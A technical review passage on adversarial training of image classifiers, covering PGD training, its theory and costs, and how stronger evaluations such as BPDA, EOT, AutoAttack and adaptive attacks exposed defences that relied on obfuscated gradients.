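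A multi-step attack can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small to use the full perturbation budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that ten-step PGD on tabular cybersecurity data was stronger than FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1, even if the budget is larger.

The full training loop, with k attack steps and a learning rate η, is:

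```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    repeat k times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    G ← gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · G
```

The second clip keeps every colour value in its valid range. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per image in each batch. They argued that restarting it from several points would have added little, because each image gets a new random start the next time it appears in training.

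### Danskin's theorem

The loop's last two lines treat δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem states when this is legitimate. For a single image, let φ(θ) be the worst loss within the budget:

φ(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Suppose that L has a gradient with respect to the weights, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If the weights move in a direction h, the worst loss then changes at the rate

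φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of hᵀ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that attain the worst loss. If there is only one, the formula reduces to ∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), so the gradient of the worst loss is the ordinary gradient at the attacked image. The worst perturbation does shift as the weights change, but the shift has no first-order effect on the loss because δ* is already at the maximum.

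Deep networks don't fully meet these conditions. Common components such as ReLU units have kinks where the gradient does not exist, though Mądry and colleagues expected training never to land exactly on one. A more serious problem is that PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the worst loss in that region, but it may not lower a higher maximum elsewhere in the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the gradient at a point other than the global maximum can even be zero, which stops training from proceeding.

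Mądry and colleagues also stated a false corollary, that a step against the gradient at any worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a counterexample in which such a step raises that loss, whatever the learning rate.

A small example with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, shows how this can happen. Suppose that two perturbations a and b give the losses

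L_a = 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂ and L_b = 1 + θ₁ − 2θ₂

When both weights are zero, both losses equal 1. The gradient at a is (1, 2), so a training step on a alone moves the weights to (−η, −2η). This lowers L_a to 1 − 5η but raises L_b to 1 + 3η, so the worst loss goes up. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses to 1 − η. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* proposes a similar remedy. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the method computes gradients at several adversarial examples and looks for the combination that gives the steepest descent.

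Exact ties may be rare, but near ties are probably common, because Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost the same loss around each image they examined. Even so, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout their training runs. The counterexample removes a guarantee but does not show that training fails in practice. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although their game has a unique equilibrium that is provably robust.

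### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at ε = 0.3 with 40 attack steps of size 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 95.6% under FGSM, compared with 6.4% under FGSM for the same network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. It fell to 89.3% when PGD ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starts and an image counted as wrong if any run succeeded. Under the most damaging transfer attack, accuracy was 95.4%.

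Only three of the 32 filters in the trained MNIST network's first layer were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. The layer therefore produced three copies of the image with all pixels below some brightness set to zero, so a small change to a dark pixel had no effect. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

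For CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Seven steps can move a value by at most 14/255, so if the starting values are uniformly distributed, about one in eight can't reach a given edge of the box. They trained a standard ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives each network's accuracy under white-box attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
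|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard width, with FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard width, with PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

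The choice of inner attack affected robustness far more than network width did. Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is a sign of label leaking, and they misclassified every PGD image. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points.

Capacity mattered more for small networks. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a network whose convolutional layers had two and four filters, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. This may help explain why training on iterative attacks failed for Kurakin and colleagues, who had suspected that their ImageNet networks were too small for it.

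The PGD-trained networks also lacked two signs of gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in single-step training. First, adding a random first step made FGSM weaker against them, so the gradient at the original image gave the attack a useful direction. Second, attacks computed on the network itself lowered its accuracy more than attacks computed on another network. The wide network's accuracy was 50.0% on seven-step PGD images computed on the network itself, 64.2% on those from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on those from an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

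### Is PGD a universal first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher losses than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they were right, a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack of this kind.

For their main evidence, they ran PGD on several test images from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the runs had not all found the same maximum. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

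This is good evidence that PGD seldom gets stuck at an unusually poor maximum. But all 100,000 runs used the same loss function and the same kind of step, so they are not evidence of what a different attack might find. Even small differences in loss matter when an image is near the decision boundary. On the MNIST network, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%.

The conjecture held up fairly well for the networks that Mądry and colleagues published. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) reports that by late 2018 the best attacks had lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 88.79% on MNIST and from 45.8% to 44.71% on CIFAR-10. Other networks trained on PGD lost more accuracy. The MultiTargeted attack, which also follows gradients, lowered the accuracy of Uesato and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 network by nearly six points.

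PGD can greatly overestimate the accuracy under attack of networks with masked gradients. Zheng and colleagues trained a network without adversarial examples and gave it an input layer that nearly rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. The layer's output follows a smooth but very steep staircase, so its slope is close to zero almost everywhere and PGD has little gradient to follow. On CIFAR-10, the network had 78.01% accuracy under 20-step PGD. An attack that replaced the layer's gradient with a more useful approximation reduced this to 34.43%, below the 46.62% that Zheng and colleagues report for PGD adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had studied only ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so their tests with restarts did not reveal this problem. Accuracy under PGD is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of defence works, and even for PGD-trained networks it can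 be several points too high.

### Number of steps and step size

Once the inner attack has enough steps to cross the box, further steps add little robustness. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with steps of ε/6, twelve of which are enough to cross the box from any starting point. They varied the number of steps from 10 to 40, and the resulting networks were about equally robust.

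Step size had a clearer effect. With 20 steps, training worked best at ε/2 or ε/4 and worst at ε/8. Twenty steps of ε/8 can cover 2.5ε, more than the full width of the box, so the poor result wasn't due to the steps covering too little distance. The smaller steps also produced perturbations further from a local maximum, by Wang and colleagues' measure.

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) uses a line search to set each step size in the attack. The search starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises by at least a set fraction of the increase the gradient predicts. On MNIST, training with this search instead of fixed steps raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 87.33% to 88.71%. When the test attack also used the search, accuracy rose from 86.09% to 88.00%. The network trained with fixed steps was thus 1.2 points less accurate under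 the line search than under fixed-step PGD, which is another small exception to the universal claim.

The line search needs many extra loss calculations, so Xiong and Hsieh replaced it with a recurrent network of only 120 parameters that learns how far to move each colour value. The network takes the current gradient and a memory of earlier steps as input. They trained it alongside the classifier to raise the classifier's loss, and report that it improved on PGD in both ordinary adversarial training and TRADES.

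A poor step size does much more damage when the inner attack has few steps to correct it. *SORA* (2026) uses an inner attack that needs less computation and adapts its step size during training. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small tissue images, removing this adaptation lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.69% to 89.93%, so the change would have looked like an improvement if only clean accuracy had been measured.

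*TAET* (2025) compared step counts on training data in which some classes had many more images than others. Accuracy under attack generally improved as the number of attack steps used in training rose from 5 to 30, and 40 steps brought no further gain. The paper recommends ten steps as a compromise between robustness and training time. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 as a common setting, so the usual attack has changed little since 2017.

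### The training budget

A network trained at one budget ε usually keeps its robustness at smaller ones. The networks of Mądry and colleagues were at least as accurate when the test attack had a smaller ε than the training attack. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed the training value of 0.3. The drop fits the brightness thresholds in the network's first layer, which block changes only up to a certain size.

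A smaller budget also makes a strong inner attack less important. At small ε, the loss is often close to linear across the whole box, and FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD. Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case. Wang and colleagues found that changing the strength of the attack during training made less difference at ε = 2/255 than at 8/255.

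### Measuring how well the attack converged

The loss that an attack reaches is a poor measure of how well it has done its job, because the highest possible loss differs from image to image. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how much further the loss could still rise according to a linear approximation at the current point. They called this the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

c(xᵗ) = max over x′ in the budget of (x′ − xᵗ)ᵀg = ε‖g‖₁ − (xᵗ − x)ᵀg

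Here g is the gradient of the loss at xᵗ, and x is the original image. Suppose an image has two colour values, the budget is 8 brightness steps and the gradient is (3, −1). If the attack has moved the values by (8, −8), then c = 8 · 4 − (24 + 8) = 0, and no further gain is possible under the linear approximation. If it has moved them by (8, 4), then c = 32 − (24 − 4) = 12, because the attack raised the second value when it should have lowered it.

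An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had higher loss and lower accuracy on attacked images with lower values of c. Networks trained on perturbations with lower c tended to be more robust, even when the average training loss was almost the same. But c is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, including at a minimum or in a flat region, so a low value doesn't rule out gradient masking.

PGD reached low values of c easily early in training and less easily later. Wang and colleagues suspected that strong attacks at the start were harmful. When they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data) and PGD for the rest, the final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout.

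Their full method, dynamic adversarial training, lowers a threshold for c steadily from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 epochs. PGD stops perturbing an image once its c falls below the current threshold, so the attack starts weak and gets stronger. They compared this with standard PGD training and with an earlier curriculum method that gradually increases the number of steps. The CW attack in the table is PGD with a loss based on the gap between class scores. The wide network's figures for standard training match those published by Mądry and colleagues.

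| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide, standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide, curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide, dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The wide network gained 2.9 points under PGD but only half a point under the CW attack. Both gains are smaller than the drop that the MultiTargeted attack caused, so a stronger test could change the comparison. The eight-layer network gained nearly six points of clean accuracy, which suggests that a weak start mainly helps small networks learn the classes.

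Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result for their method. If the inner attack always brings c down to at most δ, the average squared gradient of the robust loss over T updates satisfies

(average of ‖∇‖₂²) ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise from training in batches, Δ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and L and L_θx measure how quickly the gradients change. More training shrinks only the first term, so an imprecise attack limits how close training can get to a stationary point. The constant μ comes from assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation throughout the budget. A strongly concave function has only one maximum, but Mądry and colleagues had found many maxima with lower losses between them. The theorem therefore describes an easier problem than the one PGD is used to solve in practice.

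### When a weaker attack trains better

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that training should not use the worst perturbation once the network misclassifies the image. A strong attack can push an image far across the decision boundary, among images of another class, and the network then has to fit examples of both classes in the same place. They trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of one of its later layers. The classes were clearly separate for clean images and heavily mixed under 20-step PGD. They overlapped much less when PGD stopped at the first misclassification.

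Friendly adversarial training runs PGD and checks the network's prediction before every step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. With τ = 0 it stops immediately, and if τ equals the maximum number of steps, the method is ordinary PGD training. If the network never misclassifies the image, the attack runs for the maximum number of steps. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause an error, so the training examples become harder without the need for a fixed schedule.

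The theoretical argument is that robust error depends only on whether a perturbation causes a mistake, not on how large the loss is. If the loss is always at least 1 for a misclassified image, the smallest loss among the misclassified perturbations is enough to bound the error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used this to derive a tighter upper bound on robust error than one based on the maximum loss. Like the TRADES bound, it holds only if the search is exact. They report higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training, competitive robust accuracy and fewer gradient calculations.

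Cross-entropy can also lead the attack away from errors. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is still correct. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, which causes an error at a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) examine this use of a substitute loss to explain why adversarial training produces too little robustness. They argue that the attacker and the defender should not share one objective.

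Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), also from 2020, keeps the PGD attack and changes the loss used to update the weights:

−log p_y(x′) − log(1 − max over j ≠ y of p_j(x′)) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) )

Here x′ is the attacked image, and p_j is the probability that the network gives to class j. The first two terms raise the probability of the correct class and lower that of the strongest wrong one. The last is the TRADES penalty multiplied by 1 − p_y(x). The multiplier is 0.05 for a clean image whose correct class has a probability of 0.95, and 0.80 for one at 0.20. MART therefore gives the penalty the most weight on images whose correct class has a low probability even without an attack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues combined this loss with early stopping.

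In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) leave half of each training batch unattacked. They start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the directions along this surface at each training image. Each perturbation has a part along the surface and a part pointing away from it. The method trains on attacked images for the half of the batch whose perturbations have the largest part along the surface, and on clean images for the rest. On CIFAR-10, batches whose perturbations had a smaller part along the surface tended to have a higher loss, so the method tends to leave out the perturbations that hurt the network most. They report that this consistently improves clean accuracy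 while maintaining robustness.

These results suggest that the perturbation with the highest loss isn't always the best one to learn from, especially early in training or when the network already misclassifies the image. They don't justify using a weak attack throughout training, which left the FGSM-trained networks with no accuracy under PGD. With few training images, adversarial training can also lower robust accuracy, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found for a class of visible perturbations in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*.

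### The cost of multi-step training

Each PGD step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. The weight update needs another of each. Training with k attack steps therefore takes about k + 1 forward-backward passes per update, compared with one for ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps on MNIST, which takes 41 passes per update. A bigger computer can process more images at once, but the steps for each image have to run in order because each starts from the previous step's result.

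*Robust Alignment* trains for 110 epochs in most of its experiments. On the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, ordinary training for 110 epochs takes 5.5 million forward-backward passes, counted per image, and training with a ten-step attack takes about 60 million. Zheng and colleagues observed that PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took a few days on a single graphics processor in 2018, while ordinary training took several hours. They considered PGD adversarial training infeasible for ImageNet at the time.

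Among the refinements, friendly adversarial training needs fewer passes because it stops the attack early. The method of Yi and colleagues takes 1.24 times as long as standard adversarial training, even with the surface directions already computed and stored.

In *TAET*, training time per epoch rises almost linearly with the number of attack steps. An epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40, or about 6.2 seconds per step plus a fixed 23 seconds. Because of the fixed time, going from 10 to 40 steps made training 3.2 times as long, less than the 3.7 times expected from the number of passes alone.

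## Stronger tests and the defences that failed them, from 2018

Most of the robust accuracies in the last section were measured by each method's designers, who ran PGD attacks on their own networks. From 2018, other researchers retested published defences with attacks that still work when a network's gradients are misleading. PGD adversarial training lost a few points of robust accuracy, but most of the newer defences lost far more, including several variants of adversarial training that had appeared to improve on it.

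### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble adversarial training, which appeared at the same conference, because it claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. They found that seven of the nine defences relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

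Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking that comes from the design of the defence, not from training. Some component of the defence leaves an attack without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds its input.
- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices while classifying an image.
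- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classification.

The table gives each defence's accuracy under the new attacks. The L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015.

| Defence | Dataset | Obfuscation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
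| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |

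### An attack for each kind

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence passes each image through a function g, such as rounding or noise removal, before the classifier f sees it. The attack runs g normally when it computes the prediction. When it computes the gradient, it replaces g with a similar function that has a usable slope. Many defences change the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x and the replacement can simply be x itself:

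∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Each step is less accurate than a step along a true gradient, so the attack often needs more of them.

Thermometer encoding shows how this works. It turns each colour value x into a row of l bits, where bit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Moving 0.66 to 0.67 changes no bits, so the gradient is zero. BPDA replaces bit k with max(x − k/l, 0), which has a slope of 1 wherever the bit is on. (Rounding this quantity up gives back the encoding. The paper says to round down, which would turn nearly every bit to zero.)

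A network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the designers' own attack, but 0% under BPDA. When the designers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they reported 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%, well below the 47% for PGD adversarial training alone. The network had been trained on the designers' weaker attack and could not resist a stronger one. Their paper already contained a sign that this attack was weak, because their white-box attack reduced accuracy only to 80%, while adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

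For stochastic gradients, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), relies on the gradient of an average being the average of the gradients. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units in every layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step, but averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Random resizing and padding had come second in the NIPS 2017 competition. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although its designers had thought that an attack covering all the random choices would be computationally impossible.

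When a defence runs a long computation, the attacker can change variables. If the defence's cleaning loop g leaves every image of the form h(z) unchanged, the attacker searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)), which no longer contains the loop. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator, and this search found adversarial images that the generator itself can produce. In practice the replacement step was too imprecise to preserve them, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images. BPDA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%.

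### Signs of masking, and why PGD training passed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
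- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

PGD adversarial training showed none of these signs. Mądry and colleagues had run all five checks themselves, and gradient attacks on their network succeeded about as often as the team had reported. The classifier had no component that blocked the gradient, and the training attack was already close to the strongest one available. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the method was hard to use on ImageNet and that training on L-infinity perturbations gave only limited robustness to other types of perturbation.

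A defence can pass these tests without being very robust. Cascade adversarial training, which trains partly on adversarial examples from an earlier network, had a reported accuracy of 16% at ε = 0.015, and the tests lowered it only to 15%. PGD adversarial training reaches more than 70% accuracy at the same ε.

They also recommended running several attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them, because different attacks may succeed on different images.

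### AutoAttack

BPDA and EOT require someone to study the defence first. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is meant to let anyone test a defence without choosing settings. It consists of four attacks, and an image counts as an error if any of them succeeds.

The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the L-infinity box, and gives each step some momentum from the last. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. With 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87,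 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and refines its result later. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 networks, using cross-entropy loss for every attack. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks.

The two versions differ in their loss. The first uses cross-entropy, which can fail on a very confident network. If z_i is the network's score for class i (its logit) and p_i the resulting probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

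∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇ₓz_i

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero. For example, suppose three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the correct class is the first, with a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability of the second class becomes about e^−1000, which a computer stores as zero. The whole gradient is then zero, so its sign is zero and PGD does not move.

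This happens in real networks. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Dividing its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

A margin loss, max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y, avoids the vanishing coefficients because it uses the scores directly. However, its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

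DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 when the scores are multiplied by 1,000. Its gradient is therefore the same for both networks.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form that aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn:

DLR towards class t = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

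The denominator has to change because the original would make the loss exactly −1 whenever the target ranked third, and the gradient would then be zero.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, keeps the changes that help and stops after 5,000 queries.

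Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The result for the remaining network, whose designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts, differed by 0.03 points. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of AutoAttack's four components: accuracy under it was never more than 12 points above the lowest that any of the four achieved. One network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 0% under the DLR attack.

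### Claimed and retested accuracy

The table compares claimed and retested accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the claims that Croce and Hein list for each paper. The budget is 8/255 for every defence except TRADES, which uses a very slightly smaller budget of 0.031. Bilateral adversarial training perturbs labels as well as images. Jacobian-regularised training teaches the network to have input gradients that resemble natural pictures, without attacking any images.

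| Training | Clean | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training, extra images | 86.46% | 56.30% | 60.17% | 56.03% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.08% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral, first network | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
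| Bilateral, second network | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| Jacobian-regularised training | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% |

Unsupervised adversarial training lost the least accuracy. Uesato and colleagues had already tested it with the MultiTargeted attack, which also targets each wrong class separately. Against feature scattering and both bilateral networks, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss found fewer adversarial examples than the designers' own tests had, so a longer search with this usual loss would not have exposed the problem. Croce and Hein had to retrain the Jacobian-regularised network from its designers' code, so its result may partly reflect differences in training.

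Networks with high clean accuracy usually lost the most in the stronger tests. Of the 25 networks tested at exactly 8/255, nine had a clean accuracy above 89%. Eight of those nine lost more than 15 points, and the ninth had trained on additional images. None of the other 16 lost more than 12 points.

### How feature scattering failed

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, used an inner attack without labels to avoid label leaking. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch together, trying to push the set of network outputs for the perturbed images away from the set for the clean ones.

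The distance between the sets is an optimal transport distance, the lowest total cost of matching one set to the other. The cost of matching clean image i to perturbed image j is

c(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) = 1 − f(xᵢ)·f(x′ⱼ) / (‖f(xᵢ)‖₂ ‖f(x′ⱼ)‖₂)

where f(x) is the vector of class scores. The cost is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose a batch has two images. Matching each to its own perturbed version costs 0.1 and 0.2, and matching each to the other's costs 0.6 and 0.5. The first matching is cheaper, with an average cost of 0.15, and the attack changes the images to raise this minimum. It starts from a random point and takes steps of size ε along the sign of the gradient. The network then trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

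The attack therefore maximises one quantity while training minimises another, which Zhang and Wang presented as an advantage. As with the label-free attack in virtual adversarial training, pushing outputs apart does not necessarily push an image towards a wrong label. The min-max argument of Mądry and colleagues no longer applies, because the attack does not search for the highest classification loss within the budget.

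The retest suggests that the feature-scattering network learned to resist cross-entropy attacks without becoming robust. Its accuracy was 64.42% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 59.12% under Square Attack, so the black-box attack lowered accuracy more than the white-box one. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss and adding restarts lowered accuracy to 48.96%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 37.29%. Under the same three versions of Auto-PGD, the network of Mądry and colleagues had accuracies of 44.75%, 46.03% and 44.28%. Feature scattering had appeared to beat PGD adversarial training by more than 13 points but was more than seven points worse.

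### RobustBench

*RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack in 2020. RobustBench also distributes the networks so that others can attack them. Its organisers counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness at the time and thought it unclear which methods worked. They argued that adaptive evaluation takes a lot of time and cannot be standardised, but that a fixed test can be accurate if the leaderboard restricts which models it accepts.

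The three restrictions require that a model's gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero, that its output does not depend on random choices, and that it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These exclude the main designs that produce shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients, which are the defences on which AutoAttack is most likely to fail. A model can still meet all three restrictions and have gradient masking that developed during training.

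The leaderboard also accepts results from other attacks that lower a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does. In late 2020 it listed five CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 whose own papers had reported accuracy 0.01 to 0.06 points below the AutoAttack figure. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences and gave both the AutoAttack accuracy and the best known accuracy for each, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

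The 2020 results also include stronger tests of two refinements from the previous section. A network from the paper on friendly adversarial training, which stops the inner attack early, had 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above TRADES with the same architecture. A network trained with MART and additional images had 56.29%. Neither method had gained its robustness mainly through masking.

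### Adaptive attacks

In 2017 hardly any papers on defences tested against an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. One of these defences combined several networks trained to disagree. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than a baseline network.

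The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak, wrote a loss function to target that weakness, and revised the attack when it failed.

An attack should include the whole defence where possible, especially any step that processes the image before classification. If a defence has many parts, defeating one or two of them is often enough to break the defence.

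The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a perfect search for the maximum may return an image that the network classifies correctly. Cross-entropy can have this flaw, as in the earlier three-class example, where the perturbation with the higher loss caused no error. Against defences that try to detect adversarial examples, it often helps to pick a natural image from another class and perturb the original until the network's internal features for the two images match, because the detector then receives features that look natural.

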